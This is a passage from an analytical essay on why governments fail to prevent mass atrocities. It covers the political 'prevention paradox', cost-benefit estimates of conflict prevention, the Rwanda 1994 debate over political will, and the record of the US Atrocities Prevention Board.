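Campaigners had already tried to use such images as pressure in Sudan. In December 2010, the actor George Clooney and the activist John Prendergast launched the Satellite Sentinel Project, which published images of troops and damage along the north-south border, hoping to deter a new war. Sudan's army still captured the disputed border town of Abyei in May 2011.

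Social media can put pressure on perpetrators as well as on foreign governments. RSF fighters filmed themselves killing unarmed people in El Fasher and posted the videos. Within days of the city's fall, the RSF responded to the publicity by announcing that it had arrested one of the most notorious of these fighters, but the pressure came too late to prevent the killings in the videos.

The war in Ukraine shows that even abundant footage has a limited effect. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Russia-Ukraine War Reveals the Limits of "CNN Effect"* calls the war one of the most extensively documented in modern history, yet UN monitors found that 2025 was the deadliest year for civilians since 2022. Western governments sent weapons and imposed sanctions but did not send troops to fight nuclear-armed Russia.

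Publicity about a massacre may help the next place at risk more than the place where it happened. The United States threatened to defend Gorazde after days of reporting on Srebrenica, and governments acted faster on El Obeid in 2026 after the world had seen what happened in El Fasher. Coverage is only one possible reason, since officials had also learned from the earlier failure.

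## Why successful prevention earns little political credit

News coverage tends to follow killing, so when a government prevents a massacre, journalists have little to report and voters have little to notice. The government therefore gets little credit for its success, a problem known as the prevention paradox. Few people remember the UN peacekeepers who arrived in Macedonia in the 1990s, before any war had started there.

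The term "prevention paradox" has a different meaning in epidemiology. In 1981 the British epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose applied it to measures that greatly benefit a population but offer little to each person who takes part. Seat belts save many lives, for example, yet most people who wear one never have a crash in which it saves them. The political use of the term concerns leaders' reasons to invest in prevention rather than individuals' reasons to take part.

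### Costs now, benefits later and elsewhere

A leader who acts on a warning must immediately spend money, commit troops or quarrel with a foreign government, and opponents can point to each of these. The benefits come later, perhaps under a successor, and go mostly to foreigners who cannot vote for the leader. If the violence never comes, critics can say the warning was a false alarm. The economist Hannes Mueller (2017) adds in *How Much Is Prevention Worth?* that relief agencies raise money with victims' pictures and stories, which do not exist before the violence starts.

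A single peaceful outcome is weak evidence that prevention worked. Suppose a country has a 20% chance of mass violence if outsiders do nothing and a 10% chance if they act. Halving the risk would be an excellent result. But if outsiders acted in 100 such cases, 90 countries would stay peaceful, 80 of them would have done so anyway, and nobody could tell which ten the action had saved.

An observer might think it equally likely that preventive action halves a 20% risk of violence or does nothing. If peace holds, the observer should raise the probability that the action works from 50% to only 53%, which is 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8). If violence breaks out despite the action, that probability should fall to 33%. One failure therefore harms a good policy's reputation much more than one success helps it. By the usual statistical standards, researchers would need about 200 cases with action and 200 without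 to detect the difference reliably, but countries at such high risk are far too rare to provide that many.

The leader's expected gain can also differ from society's, if society includes everyone affected at home and abroad:

society's gain = (0.20 − 0.10) × H − C

leader's gain = 0.20 × B₀ − 0.10 × B₁ − K

H is the harm from mass violence, and C is the cost of acting. B₀ is the support the leader loses if violence follows inaction, B₁ is the support the leader loses if violence follows action, and K is the political damage to the leader from acting.

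If the harm is valued at $10 billion and action costs $200 million, society gains $800 million on average by acting. Suppose that acting itself lowers the leader's support by one percentage point, and that a massacre abroad lowers it by three points whether or not the leader acted. On average, the leader then loses 0.7 points more by acting than by doing nothing. If a massacre after a failed intervention lowers support by six points instead of three, that difference rises to one point. Voters could instead reward leaders whenever peace holds, but a leader who did nothing would still get that reward 80% of the time.

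### What American voters reward

The best-known evidence on whether voters reward prevention concerns natural disasters. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) compared county results in the five US presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 with federal disaster spending in the three years before each election. They controlled for lasting differences between counties, national conditions in each election year, disaster damage and the previous vote share of the president's party.

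Relief spending won votes for the president's party. An increase from $1 to $10 per person raised the party's share of a county's vote by about 0.77 percentage points, and each extra vote cost an average of about $27,000 in relief. Spending on preparedness, such as flood defences and emergency planning, had no detectable effect on the vote. From 1985 to 2004, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

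Yet Healy and Malhotra estimate that a dollar spent on preparedness prevented more than $7 of damage in a single election cycle. They put its value at about $15 when later years are included, assuming a 4% interest rate and defences that lose 6% of their value annually. Both figures are uncertain, and the standard error implies that the single-cycle benefit could be anywhere from about $1.60 to $13. They are also averages over past projects, and the next dollar would probably prevent less damage because governments tend to do the most urgent work first.

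Healy and Malhotra suggest that voters may ignore preparedness because they cannot see how bad a disaster would have been without it. Their voting results fit this explanation, known as the prevention paradox, but they did not test it directly. Larger projects earned no more credit than smaller ones. Projects completed within one presidential term also earned none, so delay is probably not the main explanation.

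The clearest difference was that voters rewarded relief paid directly to individuals, such as compensation for lost crops, but not collective relief, such as clearing debris. This may be because voters like receiving money. Only 0.4% of preparedness spending went to individuals, which is too little to show whether voters would reward prevention that paid them.

A disaster can make prevention popular for a while. In late 2006, the year after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans, 30% of residents named repairing the levees, pumps and floodwalls as one of their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, in response to a slightly different question, only 2% of the city's voters put flood protection first.

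Publicity may also help governments earn credit for prevention. In the late 1990s, a US federal programme called Project Impact gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million and involved local businesses and leaders in preparing for disasters. Between the 1996 and 2000 elections, the change in vote share for the Democrats, who held the presidency, was 1.9 points more favourable in participating counties than elsewhere. Healy and Malhotra call this only suggestive, since the counties may have differed in other ways.

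### Whether voters are short-sighted

Later research supports the idea that voters judge leaders on their conduct as well as their luck. Gasper and Reeves (2011) studied American elections for president and governor from 1970 to 2006 and found that voters punish leaders for severe weather damage but respond much more strongly to what officials do about it. This finding concerns how officials respond to damage, which is different from preventing it.

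Gailmard and Patty's *Preventing Prevention* (2019) uses a formal model to show that politicians can underspend on disaster prevention even when voters are fully rational. Because voters in the model do not know politicians' motives, they can re-elect incumbents at very high rates while being certain that those incumbents spend too little on prevention. If this is right, better information about the value of prevention might not change how people vote.

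The surveys in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, published in *The Journal of Politics* in 2025, more directly challenge the idea that voters are short-sighted. Most respondents supported prevention and candidates who pursued it, even when it meant higher taxes or less money for relief. Their support also held up against opposing arguments, and election results suggested that people vote this way.

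This may differ from Healy and Malhotra's result because survey respondents learn about a prevention policy from the survey itself, whereas many voters never hear of the flood defences that the federal government pays for in their county. If low visibility is the obstacle, leaders could earn some credit by publicising what they do.

That would be harder with foreign conflicts. Diplomats often work in private, as Britain says it has done with the Emirates, so their government cannot publicize their work while it is under way. Voters who support preventing floods at home may also not support preventing massacres abroad. Healy and Malhotra's method could not easily test this, because it compares counties that received different amounts of money, and no American county receives money for mediation in Sudan. Their finding about direct payments suggests that voters would give little credit for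 foreign relief either.

### What conflict prevention is supposed to save

Advocates often respond to the lack of political credit by arguing that prevention saves money. *Pathways for Peace* (2018), a joint study by the United Nations and the World Bank, estimated that a larger prevention system would save between $5 billion and $70 billion a year. The World Bank's launch press release led with only the upper figure.

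The estimates come from Mueller's background paper. He sorted country-years since 1975 into seven categories, including stable peace, high risk, civil war and recovery, and calculated how often countries moved between them. He then simulated fifteen years in which donors intervened in every high-risk country before violence began. The results depend on his assumptions about prevention and the damage done by war.

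| Mueller's scenarios | Pessimistic | Neutral | Optimistic |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Reduction in the risk of escalation | 25% | 50% | 75% |
| Cost of each intervention per year | $1 billion | $500 million | $100 million |
| Growth lost per year of civil war (percentage points) | 2.5 | 3.9 | 5.2 |
| Average net benefit per year | $4.8 billion | $33.3 billion | about $70 billion |

Mueller treats the neutral scenario as his main result and thinks it unrealistic that the optimistic assumptions would all hold at once. He also writes that he cannot infer how much prevention reduces the likelihood of conflict. The success rates are therefore assumptions, and the simulation cannot show that prevention works.

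Only about 11% of high-risk countries escalate within a year, so nine in ten interventions would go to countries where no conflict was about to begin. In its account of the simulations, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) describes these interventions as "in vain". At a 50% success rate, donors would need about 18 interventions, costing roughly $9 billion, to prevent one outbreak in the following year. That can still be worthwhile, because a civil war often lasts for years and then recurs. But 17 of the 18 payments would prevent no outbreak that year, and a finance minister could not identify the one that did.

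In the neutral scenario, most of the benefit would go to the countries at risk, where the lives and economic growth saved are valued at $34.2 billion. Donors would spend an average of $2.1 billion a year on prevention and save about $1.2 billion on aid and peacekeeping. Donor governments would therefore lose money over the fifteen years, and their annual savings would nearly match their costs only at the end. Prevention would still be worthwhile on humanitarian grounds, but that does little to solve a leader's political problem.

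These figures apply imperfectly to atrocities because they are based on battle deaths, which mostly exclude the deliberate killing of civilians, and because most of the benefit comes from economic growth. Mueller leaves out some other harms of war to avoid counting them twice, so his estimate of the damage may be too low.

A later model, from the International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper *The Urgency of Conflict Prevention* (Mueller, Rauh and colleagues, 2024), gives much larger returns. The paper does not necessarily represent the IMF's views. The model divides countries into twelve stages of risk and assigns each stage expected losses in economic output, lives, displacement and aid. A simulated policymaker repeatedly decides whether to pay for measures that make a country more likely to move to a safer stage.

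In the neutral scenario, each dollar spent on prevention returns $26 to $75 in countries without recent violence, up to $103 in high-risk countries with some recent violence, and $27 in countries with heavy violence. Acting early therefore does not always return more per dollar than acting late.

In the neutral scenario, policies succeed 5% of the time and cost $3 per inhabitant per year plus $40,000 for each expected death. The paper offers some evidence that such an effect is possible, since unexpectedly large improvements in government finances led to about 9% fewer conflict deaths. But that finding concerns national budgets and is little evidence of what mediators or peacekeepers can achieve.

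Much of the return again comes from economic growth. When Mueller and colleagues leave growth out and use their pessimistic assumptions, intervention pays for itself in only four of the twelve stages. They also assume that governments can start the right policy within three months of a forecast, so their model in effect has no warning-response gap.

Monnier and colleagues write that the IMF paper "found" these returns, and use them to present prevention as an investment, but simulated returns are not strong enough evidence for that. *Estimating future conflict risks and conflict prevention* shows how much such figures can depend on their assumptions. It estimates savings by 2030 of $3.1 trillion if prevention becomes 25% more effective, $6.6 trillion at 50% and $9.8 trillion at 75%. The middle figure is about thirteen times the total net benefit in Mueller's neutral scenario, although the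 two studies do not measure exactly the same thing.

### Prevention that governments do fund

Governments spend heavily on nuclear deterrence and aviation safety, even though no one can prove that an enemy would have attacked without the deterrent, and passengers do not credit regulators with preventing crashes. By contrast, Mueller reports that the UN department most clearly responsible for preventing conflict asked for $50 million to cover its priorities in 2016–17. The spending on deterrence and aviation safety shows that invisible success alone does not stop governments from acting.

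The main difference is who suffers if prevention fails. A military attack or plane crash kills a government's own citizens, and voters expect the government to answer for their deaths. In the example, if violence reduced the leader's support by 30 points instead of three, acting would gain the leader two points on average, even though voters would be no more likely to notice a success.

Aviation safety also produces much better evidence than conflict prevention does. Airlines make tens of millions of flights a year, and investigators can trace most crashes to causes that regulators can address. Deterrence lacks that evidence, but its weapons and exercises are visible, and bases and arms factories employ voters. Aviation safety and deterrence both have permanent budgets, so ministers don't have to justify a new intervention each time a risk appears.

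When voters can see prevention, governments can even do too much of it. Healy and Malhotra contrast flood defences with airport security, on which the US government spent heavily after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Passengers see the security checks on every trip, and voters may have rewarded the government for adding more checks than were useful.

The lack of credit for success matters most when leaders also expect little blame for failure, as they often do with massacres abroad. The electoral worry that Susan Rice allegedly raised over Rwanda in April 1994 was about blame. It is harder to find direct evidence that a leader rejected prevention because nobody would notice its success, and officials have little reason to write such a motive down.

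## Whether lack of political will explains inaction

A 1999 independent inquiry into the United Nations' failure in Rwanda found a "persistent lack of political will by Member States to act". Political will here means the willingness of people with authority to accept the sacrifices that acting requires. The inquiry also blamed weak analysis, missing supplies and confused command.

Power (2001), in *Bystanders to Genocide*, makes a stronger claim about the United States. She draws on some sixty interviews and hundreds of pages of declassified papers. She concludes that the government knew enough early on to save lives, and that Clinton could avoid Rwanda "at no political cost". Her argument has three premises:

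1. American leaders knew that a campaign of mass murder was under way.
2. They had options that would have saved many people.
3. They declined those options because they did not want to bear the cost.

If the first two claims are true, neither ignorance nor helplessness can explain the inaction. Evidence for the third must show that leaders refused to act because of the sacrifices involved, since they might also refuse an option they expect to fail.

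### When Washington knew

Kuperman thinks Clinton could not have known of a nationwide genocide before 20 April. Early news reports described a civil war that the Tutsi rebels were winning. The reports focused on Kigali, which had about 4% of Rwanda's population. On 18 April *The New York Times* was still reporting 20,000 deaths, which Kuperman thinks was about a tenth of the true number.

Des Forges (2000), a historian of Rwanda who worked with Human Rights Watch, puts the date much earlier. In *Shame; Rationalizing Western Apathy on Rwanda*, she argues that officials knew within two days that extremists with trained militias had murdered the country's legitimate leaders, that soldiers were killing Tutsi, and that the violence had spread beyond the capital. A CIA study three months earlier had also projected half a million deaths if violence resumed. Kuperman replied that the study was a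 low-level analysis in which only one of three scenarios was so deadly, and that Des Forges's own newspaper article of 17 April had not mentioned genocide.

Accounts of when officials knew about the genocide in Rwanda differ partly because they date different things. Officials knew within days that soldiers and militias were murdering civilians in large numbers, but they may not have been sure until later that the killers meant to exterminate Tutsi throughout the country.

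Even if the later date is right, Washington knew what was happening before the Security Council voted on 21 April, with American support, to cut the UN force in Rwanda to 270. Two days before the vote, Human Rights Watch had estimated that 100,000 people were dead. Washington had decided by 15 April to press for withdrawal. What it knew at that point is disputed, but it still wanted a drastic cut after the news got worse.

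### How many lives a force could have saved

Roméo Dallaire, the Canadian general who commanded the UN force, believed that more troops could have stopped much of the killing. Accounts differ on how much he thought could have been prevented. Two American senators wrote in May 1994 that he thought he could have prevented most of the killing. Dorn and Matloff (2000), in *Preventing the Bloodbath*, quote a version that Kofi Annan endorsed in 1998, in which 5,000 well-equipped men could have saved "thousands of lives".

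A panel of senior officers from several countries assessed Dallaire's claim at a conference in January 1997. *Preventing Genocide* (Feil 1998) draws on their discussions and concludes that a modern force of 5,000 could have stemmed the violence in Kigali and kept it from spreading to the countryside. The troops would have had to come mainly from one country and arrive between 7 and 21 April.

Dallaire's plan called for five battalions with authority to use deadly force. Two would fly in to secure Kigali while special forces silenced the extremist radio stations, and the others would move across the country in stages. Some panellists thought this too slow and wanted the whole force to land at once. They also doubted that soldiers could tell genocide from civil war on the spot, or that the rebels would halt a winning offensive once the massacres stopped.

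Kuperman is much less hopeful. In *The Limits of Humanitarian Intervention*, he concludes that an intervention ordered as soon as leaders knew of a nationwide genocide could have saved no more than a quarter of the 500,000 Tutsi who died. He reaches that death toll by subtracting about 150,000 survivors from a Tutsi population of 650,000. The total death toll was higher because the killers also murdered Hutu opponents.

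| Proposal | Ground troops | Timing | Estimated result |
|---|---:|---|---|
| Feil | 5,000 | Arrival between 7 and 21 April | Violence contained around Kigali |
| Kuperman, whole country | about 15,000 | Large massacres end by 15–25 May | 125,000 Tutsi saved |
| Kuperman, south and west only | 6,000 | Large massacres there end by 11 May | 100,000 Tutsi saved |
| Kuperman, air power only | none | Patrols or threats of bombing from late April | 75,000 Tutsi saved |

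Transport accounts for much of the delay in Kuperman's largest option. The force would have weighed 26,550 tons, so airlifting it at 800 tons a day, a rate he considers optimistic, would have taken 33 days. Troops could have controlled Kigali after about two weeks, but they would have needed four or five weeks to stop the large massacres in the countryside.

When the genocide became known matters less than it seems to. If Clinton had given the order on 8 April, then on Kuperman's timetable troops would have ended the large massacres in the first half of May. About 300,000 Tutsi were still alive in late April, and half of them survived without intervention, so the earlier order would have saved at most about 150,000 people, compared with 125,000 for the later one. Getting troops there faster would have made more difference than ordering them in earlier.

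Feil assumes a lighter force and a quicker start. His example, a brigade of the 101st Airborne Division, would have needed 90 to 100 flights by large transport aircraft. Kuperman replies that even a brigade on standby needs about a week to begin serious operations, and that half the eventual Tutsi victims were dead by 21 April, the last day of Feil's window. He also argues that killing began almost at once in most of the country, leaving less for Feil's force to contain. But Kuperman accepts that Butare and Gitarama, two prefectures with many Tutsi, largely avoided massacres until about 18 and 21 April. A force that arrived in the first ten days might have protected them.

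They also disagree about how the killers would have reacted. One of Feil's panellists, who was in Rwanda in 1994, saw that the militias did not challenge well-armed foreign troops. Kuperman expects that news of an intervention would have made the killers hurry to kill witnesses, as they did when the rebels approached. Neither can be sure, because no foreign force tried to stop the genocide in April. Another dissent, the Los Angeles Times' *Bill Clinton May Be Sorry, but the President Made the Right Choice*, put the force required at 38,000 or more.

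Power's second premise holds even if 5,000 troops could not have prevented the genocide, because her argument requires only that leaders had options that would have saved many people. Kuperman's lowest estimate of the number of people they would have saved is 75,000.

### Which opportunities were real

George and Holl suggest three tests for the claim that leaders missed an opportunity. They ask whether anyone knew of the option at the time, whether only a few steps separate it from its supposed result, and whether events had reached a turning point.

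Leaders cannot have refused an option that nobody thought of until years later. Long chains of events are doubtful because uncertainty accumulates. If each of five steps has an 80% chance of following from the one before, the whole chain has a 33% chance of happening. At a turning point, a modest action can have a large effect because events could still go either way.

Dallaire's proposal passes the first test, since he appealed for reinforcements within hours of the plane crash. But it depended on a long chain of events. The troops had to arrive quickly, calm Kigali and move into the countryside, and the rebels then had to stop fighting and return to the peace agreement. Saving lives required only the early steps, but ending the war, which was Feil's larger claim, required all of them.

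Keeping the existing peacekeepers in Rwanda does better on all three tests. Several African governments argued for it at the time, and the causal chain was short because people were already sheltering with the troops. According to Power, about 25,000 Rwandans gathered at UN positions, and the militias were generally reluctant to massacre large groups while foreigners were present. At a technical school in Kigali, some ninety Belgian soldiers guarded about 2,000 people until 11 April, when the soldiers left to help evacuate Europeans. Militiamen then killed most of the people inside.

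This protection was incomplete, because at some sites with foreign observers the killers took people away in small groups instead. Still, the decision to withdraw looks like a turning point. Human Rights Watch reports that the organisers silenced opponents and won recruits by using two weeks of international inaction to argue that their plan could succeed.

Governments had another opportunity in January and February 1994, before the killing began, when Belgium asked for more peacekeepers and a stronger mandate. The United States and Britain blocked the proposal. Kuperman thinks about 3,500 additional well-equipped troops in Kigali would have had a good chance of averting the genocide, and in his reply to Des Forges he even attributes the refusal to a lack of will. But leaders at that point had been warned of mass murder and could not be certain it would happen, so the first premise is weaker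 for this decision than for the April vote.

### The cost after Somalia

On 3 October 1993, American special forces in Mogadishu tried to capture advisers to the warlord Mohamed Farah Aideed. Somali militiamen killed 18 Americans and wounded 73, and within days President Clinton set a six-month deadline for withdrawing all American troops.

Two days after the battle, the United States voted to create the UN mission in Rwanda but made clear it would not consider sending its own troops. Dallaire had wanted 5,000 peacekeepers but requested only 2,500 because his superiors told him Washington would never pay for more. The United States covered about a third of UN peacekeeping costs, and Congress already owed the UN half a billion dollars.

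The administration was also writing a general policy on peacekeeping, Presidential Decision Directive 25, which listed sixteen factors for officials to consider. Seven applied to votes on missions without American soldiers, six more if Americans took part, and the last three if they were likely to fight. The administration published the directive only on 3 May 1994, after the Council had cut the force in Rwanda. But officials had worked on it for more than a year, and Power found that its reasoning already influenced them in April.

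Richard Clarke, who managed the directive at the National Security Council, says its purpose was to save peacekeeping, which had almost no support in the government at the time. He feared that another failure could ruin relations between Congress and the UN. Washington opposed reinforcements even from other countries because Pentagon officials worried that Americans would have to rescue foreign peacekeepers who got into trouble, as had happened in Somalia.

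Inaction, by contrast, did Clinton little political harm at home. Bob Dole, the Republican leader in the Senate, said on 10 April that the United States had no national interest in Rwanda, and a *Washington Post* editorial took much the same view a week later. The Los Angeles Times' *Remember the Blood Frenzy of Rwanda* argues more generally that American leaders do not fear political consequences for standing by during genocide. Clinton could also expect little reward for preventing one.

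This is good evidence that officials cared about the burdens of intervening, but "declined" suggests that they weighed those burdens against the lives at stake. They do not seem to have done so for American troops, since Power found that the government never debated sending them. But they did consider the humanitarian case for keeping the UN peacekeepers. In his cable of 15 April, Christopher wrote that he had taken it "fully" into account and had found "insufficient justification". He also argued that the mission could not do its job and that its soldiers were in danger. The burdens of keeping the peacekeepers therefore mattered in that decision, but so did doubt that keeping them would work.

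Other governments found troops when they wanted to. About a thousand European soldiers reached Kigali within days of the plane crash and evacuated their nationals. In May and June, UN officials spent more than a month asking for troops for an enlarged force, with little success. France then quickly assembled thousands for its own operation. The United Nations inquiry concluded that these deployments showed differences in governments' political will. A worldwide shortage of soldiers and aircraft does not explain the delay, although evacuating foreigners is easier than stopping a genocide, and France had its own reasons to intervene.

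### An explanation or another name for inaction

Explaining a government's inaction by a "lack of political will" is circular if the only evidence that it lacked will is that it did not act, and no case could then count against the explanation.

Dorn and Matloff argue that preventing the Rwandan genocide required intelligence, a capacity to intervene and the political will to use both, and that only the will was fundamentally lacking. They admit the other two were inadequate, but say governments could have developed them with more will. By that reasoning, almost any shortage of information, troops or aircraft counts as a shortage of will.

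Meyer and Otto criticise the literature for overstating the role of political will. This matters to people who warn, because they could do little except condemn leaders afterwards if will were fixed. A leader's willingness to act depends partly on how likely the violence seems and whether a response looks workable. A good warning can change both beliefs, so a leader who stays passive after a vague report might have acted on a better one.

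In *Defining Political Will* (2010), Lori Post, Amber Raile and Eric Raile try to make political will measurable. They define it as the extent of committed support among key decision-makers for a particular solution to a particular problem. Researchers can check each of the definition's four parts separately. The table applies them to the proposals for a stronger force in Rwanda.

| Part of the definition | Evidence from April to June 1994 |
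|---|---|
| Enough decision-makers to approve the policy and carry it out | Some State Department officials wanted action, but the Pentagon opposed it and the president never convened his senior advisers |
| A shared understanding of the problem, which is on the formal agenda | Officials disagreed over how far to treat the killing as civil war or genocide |
| Commitment to support a solution | The Security Council authorised 5,500 troops in May, but governments supplied few until later |
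| A solution that they all think could work | Council members were divided over whether the force should have power to fight |

Separating disagreement about what is happening from failure to supply troops is more useful than blaming weak political will in general, because the two problems need different remedies. Better analysis might help officials agree on what is happening, but it would not get governments that had already voted for a force to supply soldiers.

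However, the definition also covers some of the rival explanations. Officials who misunderstand the killing, or who honestly disagree about what would stop it, lack political will by this definition even if they would make almost any sacrifice to stop it. The narrower meaning, willingness to make sacrifices, is better for testing Power's argument because it separates will from knowledge and options.

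### Evidence that will was missing

Researchers would need records from before the decision to show that will was missing in this narrower sense. A briefing paper is not enough, because the leader may not have read or believed it. Minutes in which the leader accepts that mass killing is likely would be much stronger evidence. The records should also show that the leader's own advisers thought a plan was workable and that the leader rejected it, saying it would require too much.

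A refusal shows a lack of will only if the person who refused had the authority to approve the plan. Dallaire could not supply troops himself, and UN officials could only ask governments for them. The officials' failure to produce a force is therefore not evidence that they lacked will, although they can still be at fault for giving the Security Council poor information or not arguing hard enough.

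Comparisons can help explain inaction where records are missing. If a government acts once doing so becomes less risky or expensive, while its information and military options stay the same, those burdens had probably held it back. If it acts after receiving new information or a new plan, that suggests another cause. Researchers should also look for competing aims. Identifying which relationship ministers were protecting tells readers more about Britain's silence on the Emirates' role in Sudan than attributing it to weak will.

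By these standards, the withdrawal of peacekeepers from Rwanda is the strongest case for lack of political will. By the time of the vote, American officials knew of killing on a huge scale, they could have supported keeping the troops, and their records show concern about the risks. The evidence that lack of will explains why the United States did not intervene itself is weaker, because nobody gave the president a plan to accept or reject.

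It is harder to tell whether delay after a decision reflects a lack of political will. A former American diplomat in Kigali recalls in The Foreign Service Journal (2019) that at a meeting in late May 1994, after the Council had approved the larger force, officials discussed what colour to paint its armoured vehicles. George Moose, the State Department's top official for Africa, called the response bureaucracy at its worst. Senior leaders may not have cared enough to speed up delivery of the vehicles, or nobody at the meeting may have been responsible for getting them to Rwanda.

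## Giving one office responsibility: the US Atrocities Prevention Board

A warning of mass killing usually reaches several offices at once. An embassy, an intelligence agency and a human rights bureau may each assume that another will act on it. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility. In a 1968 experiment by John Darley and Bibb Latané, 85% of participants who thought they alone could hear a stranger having a seizure went for help before it ended, compared with 31% of those who thought four others were also listening.

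If five bystanders each have a 31% chance of helping and decide independently, at least one will help about 84% of the time. Governments face a harder problem because one office can rarely respond alone. If a response needs three offices, and each independently has a 31% chance of doing its part, all three will do so only about 3% of the time.

The usual proposal is a responsible office, a named person or body that must receive warnings, bring them to a decision and answer for the result. How much it can do depends on which of four powers it has:

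- to receive warnings
- to force a meeting, so that other officials have to state a decision
- to spend money without waiting for another department's budget
- to overrule regional desks, the offices that manage relations with particular countries and may not want to upset their governments

### From the task force to the board

The United States has tried most fully to give one office responsibility for preventing atrocities. The main account is *Atrocity Prevention Under the Obama Administration* (Pomper 2018), by Stephen Pomper, who chaired the Atrocities Prevention Board and interviewed more than 30 people, mostly former senior officials. It begins with a task force led by Madeleine Albright and William Cohen, Clinton's former secretaries of state and defense. In December 2008, the task force argued that cabinet members are too busy to manage a crisis that simmers for months, and proposed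 a standing committee of assistant secretaries, who run the State Department's bureaus, and their equivalents elsewhere in government.

Barack Obama took office six weeks later and brought Samantha Power onto his National Security Council staff. In August 2011 he issued a directive that called preventing mass atrocities a "core national security interest" and ordered the board's creation. Two former senior officials later told Pomper that "strong" or "important" might have been more accurate than "core". When Obama launched the board on 23 April 2012, Albright and Cohen (2012) welcomed it as one of their key recommendations.

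The National Security Council's lawyers had advised that the board could sit at only three levels: the cabinet, its deputies or the assistant secretaries. Nobody expected cabinet members or deputies to find the time, so the board became a committee of assistant secretaries that reported to the deputies. David Pressman, who held a new post for atrocity prevention at the council, thought the board had lost its most valuable role, visibly pushing senior policymakers into hard choices.

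The White House's *A Comprehensive Approach to Atrocity Prevention, Three Years On* (2015) describes a board of senior officials from ten departments and agencies, chaired by a National Security Council official. Several of the first members outranked assistant secretaries. One was Donald Steinberg, deputy head of the US Agency for International Development (USAID), who had been responsible for Africa at the council during the Rwandan genocide.

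The board met monthly, and its working group met about once a week. Intelligence analysts briefed members on emerging risks and helped the working group draw up a calendar of countries to examine. Embassies and campaigners could also draw attention to a case. After one or two meetings, the board normally handed the country back to regional officials and checked on progress later. It generally did not take up countries that a committee of equal or higher rank was already handling, such as Syria, Libya and Sudan, unless it had something particular to add.

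| Power | What the board had under Obama |
|---|---|
| Receive warnings | Monthly intelligence briefings and, from 2013, an intelligence estimate of the risk of mass atrocities worldwide |
| Force a meeting | Yes, among assistant secretaries; the deputies were to review its work twice a year and the cabinet once |
| Spend money | No budget of its own; the State Department later obtained a modest sum for related projects |
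| Overrule regional desks | No; it depended on their cooperation |

Even at this level, the board's power to call a meeting had some effect. When the board announced one, the regional committee would sometimes hurry to meet first and claim the subject for itself. Pomper's colleagues called this the "APB effect".

The lack of money also reduced the board's influence. State Department representatives found it hard to win over regional bureaus unless the officials promoting the board's plans could help pay for them.

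A determined department could also block the board. Most agencies wanted an executive order letting the government impose financial sanctions on perpetrators of atrocities anywhere, without first setting up a programme for each country. The Treasury objected that its small staff could not meet the expectations this would create, and it prevailed even after a cabinet-level meeting. Congress created a narrower global power in 2016 and the Trump administration adopted a broader one in 2017, so the idea had been workable.

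### What the board did

Burundi is the best evidence that the board was useful. President Pierre Nkurunziza's second term was due to end in 2015, and by 2012 he seemed likely to seek a third, which many people thought the country's peace accords forbade. The Africa offices at the State Department and the National Security Council had nearly 50 countries to cover and little time for a small country at peace. But embassy staff were worried, and the board sent a team from several agencies to assess the danger. USAID and the State Department found extra money to prevent violence.

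In 2014 Power, by then ambassador to the UN, became the most senior American official to visit Burundi. When the crisis came the following year, US officials at every level already knew the country. They pressed neighbouring Rwanda to stop instigating opposition violence, and the US government imposed sanctions on figures from both sides.

Burundi did not return to the mass slaughter of earlier decades, though killings continued and the crisis dragged on. Pomper accepts that nobody can know whether the US government would have acted without the board, or whether its actions changed the outcome. It is clearer that the board brought attention and money to a neglected country three years before the crisis.

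The board contributed less in the Central African Republic. A mainly Muslim rebel alliance, the Séléka, captured the capital, Bangui, in March 2013, and Christian and animist militias later began attacking Muslims. The board discussed the country several times but could not identify any influence the United States had over the armed groups.

Early one Saturday that December, Power forwarded Susan Rice, who was now Obama's national security adviser, an email describing the violence in Bangui. Rice passed it to her deputy, Tony Blinken, who called a meeting of the deputies for later that morning. Regional experts had spent months preparing options, and within 48 hours officials had set all of them in motion, including up to $60 million in defence support for French and African troops and $40 million for peacekeeping.

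Calling a meeting made the difference here too, but the people in the room could commit aircraft and money, which the board's members mostly could not. A review that Pomper cites faults the board for failing to produce action in the first ten months of 2013, when the Séléka killed many civilians. A former official replied that the government had used that time to prepare. Those preparations helped in December, but they came too late for the civilians already killed.

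The board did better in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, where President Joseph Kabila was trying to stay in office past his final term. In 2015 the head of the council's Africa office was new and still learning the job, so the board took over the planning. Officials prepared sanctions on people progressively closer to Kabila and his family. At the end of 2016, talks led by Catholic bishops produced a deal for elections in which he would not stand, but his government kept delaying the vote.

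Burma shows that attention alone can achieve little. In October 2012 the board discussed violence against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, a few weeks before Obama was due to visit. The visit gave Washington some leverage, and Power obtained a promise of decisive action from the Burmese government. The government repeatedly made promises it did not keep. In 2017 the army drove more than 600,000 Rohingya from the country.

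### Whether the board made a difference

Former officials mostly praised the board for making the government pay attention to neglected countries. Jeremy Weinstein, a former member, told Pomper that without such a process "Burundi risks getting lost in the Africa bureau's inbox". Jake Sullivan, formerly Vice President Biden's national security adviser, thought another administration would have done nothing about the Central African Republic.

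These witnesses were judging their own work, and most were speaking to a former colleague. An outside evaluation, GPPi's *In the Shadow of Syria* (2017), also found that the board made key contributions to handling particular episodes, but described the administration's overall results as "mixed". Pomper later called the policy "ambitious and untested" in an essay for Crisis Group.

Pomper found that the board worked best when nobody else was making policy on a country, regional experts joined in and the embassy was supportive. Regional officials are also least likely to object under those conditions. The board's record is therefore little evidence of how it would have done against regional officials determined to protect relations with a government, as British and American diplomats did with Khartoum in 2004. The record also makes the board look better because it handed over or avoided the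 cases where it had least to offer.

Other critics complained that outsiders could not tell what the board did. The National Interest's *Why Is Obama Suppressing the Atrocities Prevention Board?* called it "ineffective and useless" and doubted that it had helped to identify the threat to the Yazidis, a religious minority whom Islamic State tried to exterminate in Iraq in 2014. Pomper says that senior leaders were already discussing whether to intervene when the board met, and that the board gave them information on where civilians were. In evidence to the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the House of Representatives, the board was also urged to become more visible and demonstrate its effectiveness. But it worked with classified material and kept its discussions inside the government, so it had difficulty defending its record and could not embarrass a president who ignored it.

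### Syria

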